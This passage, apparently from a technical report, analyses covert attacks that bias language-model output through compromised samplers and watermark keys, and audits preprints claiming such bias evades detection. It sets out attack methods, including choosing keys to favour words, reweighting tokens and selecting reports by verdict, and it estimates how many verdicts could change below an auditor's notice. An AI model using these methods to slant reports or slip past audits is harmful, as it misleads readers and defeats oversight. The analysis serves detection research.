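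They remedied the unintended shifts by generating two to four watermarked answers and keeping the one that a separate scoring model preferred. This barely affected detection. With the green list on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector missed 6.5 percent of ordinary watermarked answers and 6.4 percent of answers chosen as the better of two. This is also direct evidence that seed selection leaves a watermark in place, whatever the person selecting prefers.

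In *Signature vs. Substance*, Guo, Smith and Uchendu (2025) measured the tone of an OPT model's output with and without four watermarks, using a sentiment classifier.

| Text | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 47% | 35% | 18% |
| Green list | 44% | 29% | 27% |
| EWD | 43% | 39% | 18% |
| Unbiased | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| SIR | 68% | 20% | 12% |

SIR, which uses a trained network to compute its bonuses from the meaning of the preceding text, shows by far the largest change. In Guo and colleagues' figures, the Unbiased watermark, a distortion-free scheme, moved 11 percent of the texts to another sentiment category, compared with 9 percent for the green list and 4 percent for EWD. They nevertheless describe it as close to the original in sentiment.

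The paper doesn't give the number of texts behind this table, so it is unclear how much these differences mean. The dataset had about 10,223 prompts. If the classifier rated that many texts per watermark, each share would vary by about half a percentage point by chance. With only 100 texts, each share would vary by 4 or 5 points, and the rise in positive texts under the green list could easily be luck. SIR's jump from 47 to 68 percent negative would be hard to explain by chance even with 100 texts. The paper contains no significance test. It also names the model as OPT-1.3B in one place and OPT-13B in another.

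As Guo and colleagues describe it, EWD differs from the ordinary green list in how the detector weighs tokens. If the two generate text in the same way, their sentiment shares in the table should match, but they differ by 9 points for positive texts and 10 for neutral ones. Different keys, different settings or a small sample could each produce such gaps. Guo and colleagues didn't run any scheme under several keys, so nobody can tell from their data whether the scheme or the key caused a shift.

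Anthropic reports that watermarking showed no effect on content, creativity or readability in its own tests, but gives no figures. It also cites a Google DeepMind trial in which Gemini users gave watermarked and unwatermarked answers similar ratings. Such ratings measure satisfaction and could miss a bias, because readers may be just as satisfied with a slightly overoptimistic credit report.

### How outsiders could learn a key

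Knowing a key gives an attacker less power than choosing it, but it is enough to forge watermarked text or carry out an aware attack. The simplest way for a key to leak is for a watermarking library to include an example key that the operator never replaces, since anyone can read it in the published code. Whoever wrote that default has also chosen the key for every such operator, much as the constants of Dual EC came from its designers.

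Outsiders can also infer a model's green and red lists from word statistics in its outputs, according to *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025).

In *Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models*, Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues (2025) estimated the key of a distortion-free scheme whose key is a list of secret numbers between 0 and 1. They reduced the vocabulary to two symbols. At each position, the model outputs the first symbol if the secret number is above a certain probability and the second otherwise, so each output gives a lower or upper limit for the number. If the probabilities are evenly spread, 100 outputs narrow the number down to an interval about 0.02 wide on average. The researchers used the midpoint of the interval as their estimate.

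In tests on OPT-125M, a very small model, forged texts passed the detector (at p < 0.05) after about 20 symbols, as did texts made with the real key. When 5 percent of the data was corrupted, forgeries needed more than 45 symbols to pass.

This result falls far short of breaking a commercial watermark. The method needs the model's probabilities at every step, as predicting the random stream does, and an outsider may not have them. The test of misaligned texts shifted the starting point in the key by only two places. Reynolds and colleagues leave the extension to a full vocabulary for future work.

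### Why not simply change the prompt?

A hidden instruction in the prompt is easier than searching for a key, and more flexible because it can apply to one issuer and not another. A chosen key favours certain words wherever they fit, and anyone who later replaces it must keep the old key to verify old texts.

Biasing the output through the key is attractive because nothing else has to change. An auditor who compares the weights, the prompt, the sampler's code and the random number generator with their approved versions will find no differences. The watermark still verifies at full strength, and the provider has a legitimate reason to keep the key secret, because anyone who knows it can forge the watermark. The method may also suit an insider who manages keys but has no access to prompts, or a supplier whose code generates the keys.

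Choosing the key to favour certain words works best with a fixed list or a heavily repeated phrase, and large providers such as Google and Anthropic use schemes without a fixed list. The remedy is to derive the key from randomness that nobody could choose.

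## From more frequent words to a different opinion

Reweighting, seed selection and a chosen watermark key can all make the word "positive" appear more often. This changes a reader's opinion only if the text also reaches a different conclusion and the reader believes it.

A text's verdict doesn't always depend on how often it uses favourable words. "A positive outlook is no longer realistic" contains a favourable word, but its verdict is unfavourable. Replacing "negative" with "positive" in the one sentence that states the outlook reverses the verdict of a 500-token report while changing only 0.2 percent of its tokens.

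### Counting favourable words

The 2026 experiments on reweighting measured only word frequency. Yao and colleagues came closest to a realistic case. Using a green-list watermark with δ = 2, they gave Qwen2-7B-Instruct 50 prompts for credit assessments and 50 for investment recommendations, each asking for a favourable or unfavourable judgement. They then counted the favourable words in the answers, such as "stable", "positive" and "upgrade" in a credit assessment.

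| Share of favourable words | No watermark or attack | Watermark only | Aware attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit assessments | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Investment recommendations | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.040 |

The aware attack multiplied the target rate by 1.8 in credit texts and 1.9 in investment texts, compared with watermarked text. The blind attack multiplied it by 2.7 and 3.1. But the blind texts had z-scores of zero, so they probably carried no watermark, and unwatermarked text is a fairer baseline for them. Against that baseline, the blind attack multiplied the rate by 2.5 in both scenarios.

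In a text of 500 tokens, a rate of 0.012 means 6 favourable words and a rate of 0.022 means 11. If all 50 credit texts were this long, the total number of favourable words rose from 300 to 550. Chance alone would typically change this difference by about 30 words, or somewhat more because favourable words tend to cluster in the same texts. The increase is therefore probably real, although the preprint does not report how much the rate varied between prompts.

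Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured keyword frequency, not the probability of a different rating, and that their experiments can't connect the two. By their figures, an upgrade of one notch lowers a company's borrowing costs by 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points, or $2.5 million to $7.5 million a year on a debt of $1 billion. The experiments don't show whether five extra keywords would raise a rating, or by how many notches.

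Yao and colleagues' model of the market has a similar gap. In it, an investor gives weight α to the AI's signal and the rest to independent analysis, so a bias of size Δ in the signal shifts the investor's estimate by αΔ. The shift matters once it exceeds the noise ε from other sources, which means Δ has to exceed ε/α. Because α is at most 1, that threshold is never below ε. Their conclusion that arbitrarily small biases can distort prices materially as α approaches 1 therefore doesn't follow from the model.

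### Target rates that don't match

Elsewhere in the same preprint, the target rates are about ten times as high. Yao and colleagues compare several attacks on credit assessments and report a rate of 0.220 for both reweighting and an instruction injected into the prompt. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* reports a rate of 0.221 for the same model on financial prompts without any attack. If the two preprints counted the same words, neither of these two attacks had any effect.

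Two settings appear in more than one table, with different results. The last column shows what blind reweighting would produce from a natural rate of 0.013 if earlier words did not influence later ones. An aware attack, which boosts only green target words, should produce less.

| Setting | Aware rate in one table | Aware rate in another | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.3, b = 10 | 0.035 | 0.227 | 0.044 |
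| a = 0.7, b = 30 | 0.352 | 0.495 | 0.20 |

The value of 0.035 fits the calculation, and the corresponding blind rate of 0.052 roughly fits it too. The other three values are too high for a set of words that makes up 1.3 percent of normal text, which suggests that the researchers used a broader set in some experiments without saying so. A natural rate above 0.2 means that more than one token in five already belongs to the target set. A short list of words like "upgrade" couldn't make up that share of ordinary prose, so the set must include very common tokens, unless the texts were highly repetitive.

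A broader set doesn't resolve the conflict either. In their test of defences, Yao and colleagues call a target rate of 0.239 the natural level. One of their tables lists a rate of 0.227 at a = 0.3 and b = 10, so by this standard the attack made the target words rarer. They also equate the natural level with the green-list share γ = 0.25, which is unrelated to how often target words occur.

The tests on other models and other watermarks used only three prompts each, which the preprint lists among its limitations. In one of these tests, FinGPT, a model trained on financial text, had a blind rate of 0.226 and an aware rate of 0.022. Yao and colleagues attribute this tenfold gap to the model's specialised vocabulary, but with three prompts a single repetitive text could also explain it. The 50-prompt experiment is the only solid evidence here that reweighting makes favourable words more frequent,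 and the increase it found was a few words per page.

### Feedback through the context

Even the increase in that experiment is larger than the attack's reported strength would suggest. Yao and colleagues give b = 2 and a = 0.3, which can multiply the probability of the target words by at most 1 + a(b − 1) = 1.3 at any step, but the measured factors were 1.8 and 1.9. They say the effect compounds because the code boosts different words at different steps. Boosting many words can't have this effect by itself, because the 1.3 limit applies to all the target words together at every step, and so also to the average over the text.

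The rate can exceed this limit only if earlier words raise the natural probabilities of later ones. After the model has described the cash flow as "stable" and the management as "positive" about next year, it may be more likely to use such words again, even at steps where the attack is inactive.

A simple model shows how strong this feedback would have to be. Let p be the natural target rate, r the rate under attack, and A the factor by which the attack raises the probability at each step. Suppose that raising the target rate in the earlier text by some amount raises the natural probability of further target words by a share k of that amount. Then

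r = A × (p + k(r − p)), which gives r/p = A(1 − k)/(1 − Ak).

Without feedback, k is zero and the rate rises by a factor of exactly A. With A = 1.3 and k = 0.5, it rises by a factor of 1.86, close to the measured values. The aware attack boosts only green words, so its A is below 1.3 and the feedback would have to be stronger. Nobody measured k in these experiments, and a larger b than the one mentioned would explain the results equally well. With b = 10 and a = 0.3, the rate more than triples without feedback.

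The results in *Blind PRNG Hijacking* also suggest feedback. Under the aware attack, the target rate was 0.404 in texts of 500 tokens and 0.615 in texts of 2,000. A constant bias without feedback would keep the rate the same at both lengths. If the shorter texts were the openings of the longer ones, the rate averaged 0.69 over the last 1,500 tokens. However, the preprint doesn't report how the rate changes with length in clean text, and text that loops over target words would also raise the rate.

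A higher target rate doesn't necessarily make a text more convincing. In the blind attack on the medical model BioMistral, 92 percent of all tokens belonged to the target set, and a report made almost entirely of target words would probably be unreadable.

### One token that changes the outcome

Feedback matters most where one choice determines much of what follows. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looked for such points in GPT-3.5's answers. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues had the model write one answer, then returned to each token, substituted every alternative to which the model gave a probability of at least 5 percent, and generated 30 continuations from each. This showed how the likely final answer changed from token to token.

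One question was about an American actress born on a particular date. The model leaned towards the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until it wrote "Mia". After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. If the model had written "Robin" there instead, the outcome would have been different.

The share of answers with at least one sudden shift varied widely by task. It was 63 percent for puzzles about the last letters of names, 43 percent for exam questions, 27 to 32 percent for three sets of maths and multi-step factual questions, 7 percent for short stories, and zero for a simple coin-flip task. Each figure comes from only about 30 examples.

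These percentages count shifts along the path the model actually took. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model finishes an answer without drawing any alternative token that would strongly change the likely outcome. For stories, where the model had to end with one of two given sentences, this chance averaged 27 percent. Most draws don't change the outcome, but a whole text contains many opportunities to change it.

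The token that decides an outcome often has no obvious connection to it. In one maths problem, the likely answer changed from $3,528 to $504 depending on which token followed the words "weekly consumption", and one alternative was an opening bracket. An adversary who only boosts a list of favourable words would miss such tokens. An adversary who can set individual draws could use them, but would first have to find them, and Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens to analyse one answer.

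In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much one token can lower the chance of a correct answer, using maths answers by seven open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They generated 64 continuations from each position and called a token a cliff if it lowered that chance by clearly more than 10 percentage points. They then took wrong answers that contained a cliff and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first one. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60 percent of the continuations from before the cliff token were correct, compared with 23 percent of those from after it.

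A bad token isn't always decisive, since 32.4 percent of answers with a cliff still ended correctly. In one case, the chance of success fell to 16 percent, then recovered to 80 percent after the model wrote "But wait" and checked its arithmetic. The visible mistake can also appear somewhere other than the bad token, as a calculation error does in one example from *Cliff Tokens*. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) reports the same for many tokens after which no sampled continuation succeeded.

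The random draw caused only some of these failures. Depending on the model, 38 to 82 percent of cliff tokens were the model's most likely token, so greedy decoding would have picked them too. For Llama-3.1-8B, 53 percent of the cliffs were less likely tokens selected by the draw, although such tokens made up only 5 percent of its text. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 18 percent. Within both model families, this share fell as the models got larger.

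### Models defend what they have written

An early verdict can also shape the arguments that follow. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are too hard to answer in one step, such as whether a large number is prime. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" in 95.67 percent of its answers and ChatGPT in 98.40 percent. Whenever either model began with the wrong word, it went on to justify that answer.

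GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 isn't prime and justified this by falsely claiming that it equals 13 × 745. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides the number, GPT-4 correctly answered no. Across the three sets of questions, GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of its own false justifications when shown them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67 percent.

These models are now old, and their errors depended on the answer format. The models made far fewer errors when Zhang and colleagues told them to think step by step, so that the reasoning came before the verdict. The remaining errors still tended to produce further false claims. Reasoning first therefore moves the vulnerable point from the verdict to the early steps of the argument.

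*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured a related effect in newer open models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model still made fewer unsupported claims overall. Its next claim was unsupported 29 percent of the time after a supported claim and about 50 percent of the time after an unsupported one. For the smallest model, the rate after a supported claim was 74 percent.

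Part of this pattern may come from the subject matter, because a model that knows little about one detail may know little about the next. Chakrabarti tried to rule this out by looking only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which removes differences between topics but not within them. In a more direct test, he changed the sampling probabilities after an error by comparing them with a stronger model's. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 percent, which suggests that choices made during sampling influence later errors. The result comes from a preprint by one researcher at his own company.

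### The case of a one-word verdict

In the running example, reweighting with b = 2 raises the probability of "positive" from 0.20 to 0.33. Out of 100 reports, about 13 change to "positive", about 8 from "stable" and 5 from "negative". If the code is active only 30 percent of the time, about 4 reports change.

This would hardly change a count of favourable words. At the rate Yao and colleagues measured in watermarked credit texts, 100 reports of 500 tokens each contain about 600 favourable words. Their examples of favourable words include both "stable" and "positive", so replacing one with the other leaves the count unchanged. Only the 5 reports that switch from "negative" would add a word each, an increase of less than 1 percent. Conversely, the attack that nearly doubled the count might not have changed any verdict.

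The choice of target words matters for the same reason. If the adversary boosts "stable" and "positive" together with b = 2, the probability of "stable" rises from 0.50 to 0.59, that of "positive" rises only from 0.20 to 0.24, and that of "negative" falls from 0.30 to 0.18. Such a list mostly makes bad verdicts less likely and only slightly raises the chance of the best one.

If the outlook comes first, the model writes the remaining 499 tokens with the changed word in its context. The evidence on snowballing suggests that the model will then argue for "positive" by selecting strengths and playing down weaknesses. There is also less to correct than in a maths problem, because all three verdicts were plausible to begin with. Still, if the prompt contains a table of rising debts, the rest of the report may contradict its first sentence. None of the 2026 experiments forced a verdict and then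 examined the argument that followed.

The same attack has much less effect on a verdict at the end of a report, because the analysis before it has usually made one verdict almost certain. Suppose the analysis gives "positive" a probability of 0.98 in one fifth of the reports and 0.005 in the rest. The average is still 0.20, but doubling the weight of "positive" raises it only to 0.206, so the verdict changes in fewer than 1 report in 100, rather than in 13.

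To change a verdict that comes late in a report, the adversary would have to influence the analysis before it. Suppose a report makes 21 independent judgements and ends favourably if at least 11 of them are favourable. If each judgement has a 0.41 probability of being favourable, about 20 percent of reports end favourably. Reweighting every judgement with b = 2 raises that probability to 0.58 and the share of favourable reports to about 78 percent. If the code is active only 30 percent of the time, the share is about 36 percent. Small tilts in the same direction can therefore add up to a changed verdict, although the actual effect could be much smaller because real judgements depend on one another and on the issuer's figures.

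### Selecting by verdict

Someone who selects among finished reports can read each one, or have another model read it, and keep one that argues convincingly for the conclusion they want. They don't have to rely on word counts, which would include "positive" even when it appears in a negative sentence.

Selection also takes fewer tokens when the verdict appears early. Generating eight complete reports of 500 tokens each takes 4,000 tokens. If the verdict appears within the first 10 tokens, the adversary can generate eight openings, keep one that contains "positive", and complete only that report. This takes 570 tokens and gives the same 83 percent chance of a favourable verdict.

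Selection also works well with reweighting. With b = 2, a single report says "positive" 33 percent of the time, and the better of two does so 56 percent of the time. When selecting among eight reports, the rate is 96 percent with reweighting and 83 percent without it.

The experiments on cliff tokens show how much repeated sampling can change an outcome. Even when Ko and colleagues kept the harmful token, 64 new continuations included at least one correct answer for 67 to 100 percent of the problems, depending on the model and benchmark. Without the token, they included one for every problem. Repeated sampling would also help someone looking for a favourable answer, whether or not it was correct.

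### One component and many reports

A bias that changes a small share of reports can still matter if the same software writes many of them. Yao and colleagues compare the risk to SolarWinds, where one compromised update reached 18,000 organisations. They also say that Moody's Analytics' AI-assisted workflow produces more than 10,000 issuer assessments per quarter, but they cite no source. If a compromised sampler wrote the outlook in 10,000 reports, the shift from 0.20 to 0.33 would change about 1,300 of them.

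Comparing several reports tends to cancel independent errors but not a shared bias. Suppose an investor consults three firms and acts if at least two say "positive". With honest samplers and independent draws, the investor acts 10 percent of the time. If all three firms use the compromised component, this rises to 26 percent. Comparing reports therefore increases the relative effect of the attack from a factor of 1.7 to 2.5. If only one of the three firms is affected, the investor acts 15 percent of the time.

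This last figure bears on a claim by Yao and colleagues, who argue that using several vendors can't reduce the risk because every model family they tested was vulnerable. Their experiments show that an attacker who controls a sampler can bias each model, but not that one attack would reach all the vendors at once. Using different models would offer little protection if they shared a compromised library, but if the vendors ran separate software, the attacker would have to break into each one.

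### When another system reads the report

Other software may also turn a small difference in wording into a large difference in action. For example, a trading program might treat a report as favourable if it contains at least 10 favourable words. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, about 8 percent of reports would pass with an average of 6 favourable words, as in the watermarked credit texts. With an average of 11, as under the aware attack, about 66 percent would pass, which is eight times as many.

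A language model that summarises the report could have a similar effect. It might reduce five pages to the single word for the outlook and leave out the reservations that would warn a human reader. It could instead correct the bias if it had access to the issuer's accounts. Yao and colleagues measured only the first text, so the size of any effect on a second system is unknown.

### What biased text does to its readers

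Experiments on readers and writers show that biased AI text can shift opinions, at least briefly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. Two others received suggestions from GPT-3, which was given hidden instructions to argue for one side.

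Writers whose assistant favoured social media were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those whose assistant criticised it were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explained part of this, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely. But the effect remained among those who spent four to six minutes on the task. On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves.

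The change in participants' stated beliefs was smaller. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. On the full answer scale, the favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, which researchers usually regard as small. Participants answered soon after the writing task, though not immediately, so the result doesn't show whether the change lasted.

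Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of those who agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed with it. Readers therefore can't be relied on to notice and report the bias from a hidden sampling attack.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 people in which reading an AI summary moved people's attitudes, intended behaviour and policy support towards the view it expressed. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but placement made no such difference to intended behaviour or policy support. An early, prominent verdict may therefore have more influence on the reader, as well as on the text the model generates after it.

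*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that conversations with models influence political attitudes. Its survey experiment compared models gently instructed to argue for one side with models told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The second condition is closer to a hidden bias, because nobody asked the model to persuade. The study also notes that a model's average political position may differ from its position on a particular subject, so a general measure of slant can miss the one topic an adversary cares about.

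None of these experiments used a manipulated sampler. Jakesch and colleagues did adjust token scores, which is mathematically the same as reweighting, but only to suppress line breaks, lists and placeholders. They used prompts to make the assistant favour one side. Those prompts also biased the text much more than the attacks in the finance experiments did, with 86 percent of the assistant's complete suggested sentences supporting the intended side. An attack that adds five favourable words to a page may have a much smaller effect on readers' opinions.

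As a rough estimate, if 13 of every 100 readers receive a changed report and their opinions shift by 0.2 standard deviations, the average shift across all readers is only 0.026 standard deviations. A survey would need about 23,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The consequences could still be large, because a single lender who relies on a changed report may decide differently about a large loan.

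Readers' suspicions can limit the effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 people discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. The chatbot was less persuasive to those who had first read that it might be biased. A sampling attack gives readers no such warning, and a valid watermark might even reassure those who think it shows that the text is accurate, when it only shows where the text came from.

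## What output tests can and cannot detect

Since readers rarely notice a slant, detecting one depends mostly on statistical tests of the text. Both preprints on reweighting claim that such tests fail. The word "undetectable" can have three meanings here:

- The output passes a given set of tests, although a different test might catch the attack.
- A tester would need more text than they can realistically collect.
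- No test can distinguish attacked output from honest output better than guessing, however much text it uses. Cryptographers often relax this to cover only tests that a computer can finish in a feasible time.

An attack that makes "positive" more frequent can't meet the strictest standard if testers see the affected reports, because anyone who counts the word in enough reports will find the difference. It could meet that standard if it acted only on requests that testers never see, such as those from a single client.

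*Blind PRNG Hijacking* calls its attack undetectable because it passes six chosen tests. Yao and colleagues instead claim that a tester would need an impractical amount of text to detect the bias.

### Six detectors and no alarm

The six detectors in *Blind PRNG Hijacking* compare attacked text with unattacked watermarked text from the same model. One measures each chosen token's rank in the model's order of likelihood. Three others measure Kullback–Leibler divergence, entropy (the model's uncertainty at each step), and the share of repeated four-token sequences. The last two, perplexity and log-likelihood, measure how probable the text is under the model.

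The researchers ran the same tests on three other attacks: paraphrasing the finished text, replacing individual tokens in it, and injecting an instruction into the prompt.

| Attack | Rank | Divergence | Perplexity | Entropy | Repetition | Log-likelihood | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware reweighting | 0.072 | 0.223 | 1.06 | 0.17 | 0.254 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Blind reweighting | 0.077 | 0.082 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.265 | 0.77 | 0 |
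| Paraphrasing | 0.082 | 0.416 | 4.10 | 1.26 | 0.012 | 2.18 | 2 |
| Token editing | 0.170 | 1.122 | 5.06 | 2.58 | 0.028 | 2.61 | 5 |
| Prompt injection | 0.091 | 0.506 | 3.59 | 1.53 | 0.042 | 2.06 | 2 |
| Alarm threshold | 0.15 | 0.774 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 2.0 | |

Yao and colleagues report the same alarm counts for credit assessments, and no alarms for any of nine combinations of attack settings.

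The comparison makes reweighting look better than it is because it counts one signal twice for both paraphrasing and prompt injection. Each triggered only the perplexity and log-likelihood detectors, and perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood.

That signal is also a poor test for reweighting, which picks words that already have a reasonable probability under the model. In the running example, an honestly sampled word has an average surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability under the model) of 1.03 nats. Suppose an adversary biases the sampling so that "stable", "negative" and "positive" appear with probabilities 0.54, 0.21 and 0.25 instead of the model's 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The average surprise is still 1.03 nats, although the output contains 30% fewer negative verdicts.

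None of the six detectors counted the target words. In the preprint's headline result, the target rate rises from 0.221 to 0.615. In a 2,000-token text, that is 1,230 target words instead of 442, an increase of about 42 standard deviations if tokens were independent. The preprint defines a successful attack as one that raises the target rate without triggering any detector in the suite, which is possible only if the suite contains no sensitive test of that rate.

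The researchers also didn't treat a raised watermark score as a sign of tampering. The usual test only checks whether the z-score is high enough, but someone with the watermark key can also check whether it is too high. A 2,000-token text like the honest ones in the preprint should score about 23, with a standard deviation of a little over 1. The aware attack's score of 55.61 is far outside this range. Even the score of 25.55 that the preprint reports for weaker settings is about 3 standard deviations above its honest score of 22.03.

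The repetition detector came closest to raising an alarm. Its readings for the two versions of reweighting were 0.254 and 0.265, which are 85 and 88 percent of the threshold, although the preprint gives 55.5 percent as the highest ratio for any detector in the aware attack. Readings for the other three attacks ranged from 0.012 to 0.042, so a threshold of 0.10 would have caught only the two versions of reweighting. The preprint doesn't report how repetitive honest text is, so the false alarm rate at that threshold is unknown.

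### Which texts did the detectors see?

The divergence readings suggest that the detectors weren't run on the texts with the headline bias. Grouping words can't increase divergence, so the divergence between two sets of word frequencies is at least as large as the divergence between their shares of target words. A rise in that share from 0.221 to 0.615 implies a divergence of at least 0.32 nats, whichever set is the reference, but the reported value is 0.223. For the blind attack, a target-word share of 0.587 implies at least 0.28 nats, but the reported value is 0.082.

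The calculation assumes that the detector compares word frequencies, which the preprint doesn't specify, and that honest watermarked text has about the same target rate as clean text. Under these assumptions, the readings fit a much weaker attack. Blind reweighting with b = 10, active at 30 percent of steps, should raise a rate of 0.221 to about 0.38, which would give a reading of at least 0.06. The preprint claims that the stronger settings also trigger no alarms, but it reports no detector readings for them.

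The text and the table differ on perplexity, as they do on the watermark scores. The text gives 575.82 for paraphrasing and about 5 million for token editing, while the table gives 4.10 and 5.06. All four values are above the threshold, so the discrepancy doesn't change the number of alarms.

The detectors ran on texts from only three prompts, and the preprint reports neither false-alarm rates nor how often each detector catches a known manipulation. Reweighting passed these six tests on a small sample, but that doesn't show that output tests fail in general.

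### A bound that promises very little

Yao and colleagues support their claim with an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between attacked and honest output, measured per token:

D ≤ a·m·ln b + ln(1 + a(b − 1)m).

Here a is the activation chance, b the reweighting factor and m the number of plausible target words at that step. To convert the divergence into an amount of text, they use

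N ≥ ln(1/α) / D,

where N is the number of tokens a tester needs and α is the false-alarm rate the tester accepts. A small D therefore means that the tester needs a lot of text. Yao and colleagues call an attack hard to detect if D is below 0.5 nats. By their own formula, however, a divergence of 0.5 nats per token guarantees only that a tester who accepts 1 percent false alarms needs at least 9 tokens.

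For their example with a = 0.15, b = 2 and m = 3, they calculate 0.312 + 0.098 = 0.41 nats, which guarantees at least 11 tokens. But the second term, ln 1.45, is 0.372, not 0.098. The correct bound is therefore 0.68 nats, which is above their own limit and guarantees only 7 tokens.

For b = 2 and m = 3, the bound passes 0.5 at an activation chance of a = 0.11. They say it stays below 0.5 at every activation chance, but their own calculation gives 1.27 nats for a = 0.3.

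Yao and colleagues also argue that a small m makes the divergence arbitrarily small, however large b is. But m counts words, so m is at least 1 at any step where the attack can act. With m = 1, b = 10 and a = 0.3, the bound is 2 nats. The bound approaches zero only if the attack rarely acts, in which case the attack's effect also disappears.

### The actual divergence

The bound is so loose because it uses the number of target words and ignores how rare they are. The exact divergence is easy to calculate. Reweighting doesn't change the relative probabilities within the target set or among the other words, so only the total probability of the set matters. If the attack raises this total from p to p′, the divergence is

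D = p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

Suppose the target set has a probability of 0.01 at every step, with b = 2 and a = 0.3. When active, the code raises this probability to 0.0198, so the average over all steps is 0.0129. The divergence is 0.0004 nats per token, about 1/3,000 of the bound for the same settings with three target words. A tester needs about 11,500 tokens to detect the bias, or 23 reports of 500 tokens each. With that much text, a tester who simply counts the target words detects the attack about three times in four, with a 1 percent false alarm rate.

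Yao and colleagues are right that nobody can detect such an attack in a single report, which would contain an average of 6.5 favourable words instead of 5. But an audit of 23 reports could detect it, and an audit that small is practical.

The calculation assumes a tester who knows the target words and the model's probabilities. A tester who has only a sample of honest text needs about 23,000 tokens from the service and about 23,000 tokens of honest text. The table shows how much text is needed at the 1 percent level, including for a tester who looks only at the verdict.

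| What the tester counts | Attack | Change in probability | Text needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| favourable words | b = 2, active 30% of the time | 0.010 to 0.013 | 23 reports |
| favourable words | b = 10, active 30% of the time | 0.010 to 0.035 | half a report |
| "positive" as the verdict | b = 2, active 30% of the time | 0.20 to 0.24 | 965 reports |
| "positive" as the verdict | b = 2, always active | 0.20 to 0.33 | 95 reports |
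| "positive" as the verdict | b = 10, active 30% of the time | 0.20 to 0.35 | 72 reports |

A general preference for favourable words appears throughout a report, so each report provides hundreds of observations of it, but only one of the verdict. An adversary who changes only the verdict is therefore much harder to catch, and also has more influence on the reader.

### A plain word count

The finance experiments can serve as a test of their own undetectability claim. Favourable words made up 0.012 of the tokens in honest watermarked credit texts and 0.022 under the aware attack. With 50 texts of about 500 tokens in each group, the tester compares two samples of 25,000 tokens. If tokens were independent, the difference of 0.010 would have a standard error of

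√((0.012 × 0.988 + 0.022 × 0.978) / 25,000) = 0.00116,

which gives z = 8.7. Chance would almost never produce such a difference.

But favourable words tend to cluster in the same texts, which lowers this figure. If tokens were independent, the count in an honest text would have a standard deviation of 2.4 around its average of 6. If the standard deviation in both groups is twice what independence implies, z falls to 4.3. At three times it is 2.9, and at four times it is 2.2, just below the one-sided 1 percent threshold of 2.33.

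The actual variation is unknown, but the four conditions used the same prompts, so a tester can compare two answers to each prompt and remove the variation that comes from the subject. Even if the counts vary twice as much as independence implies, about 35 reports in each group would be enough to detect a difference this large nine times out of ten. A word count would therefore probably have detected the attack in the same texts that triggered none of the six detectors.

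The test is easy here because the researchers chose the target words. A tester who doesn't know them could check 10,000 words separately, but would have to raise the threshold to about z = 4.75 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1 percent. If the target set has ten equally common words, each also provides only a tenth of the evidence. Together, these two effects raise the text required from 11,500 tokens to about 350,000, or 700 reports. An occasional user wouldn't collect that much, but a large provider could produce it in a day.

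### What a wide reach gives away

For a bias of size d in an average over N independent items, the expected signal in standard deviations is

d√N / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of a single item. For a verdict that is "positive" with probability 0.20, σ is 0.40. A bias of 4 percentage points gives a signal of 1 in 100 reports, which is indistinguishable from chance, and 10 in 10,000 reports. The compromised component that affects every client of a provider therefore also produces the most evidence.

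If the adversary needs to alter only a fixed number of reports, however, the signal weakens as the total grows. Changing 100 verdicts among 1,000 reports gives a signal of 7.9, but changing 100 among 100,000 gives only 0.8. The number of verdicts an adversary can change at a given signal grows with the square root of the total. At a signal of 2, which an auditor might overlook, that number is 80 out of 10,000 reports or 800 out of a million.

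The formula also assumes that the tester knows what the average would be without an attack. If company profits recover, the share of positive outlooks may rise from 20 to 24 percent even if nobody is biasing the output. A tester can control for this by running the same prompts on a trusted copy of the model. But if the trusted copy uses the same compromised library, both samples contain the bias and the difference disappears. Comparing with the service's past output has the same problem if the attack began before the records did.

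Evidence can also come from outside the text. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a manipulation large enough to distort market prices could be detected from those prices, but nobody has tested this.

### The same total for different issuers

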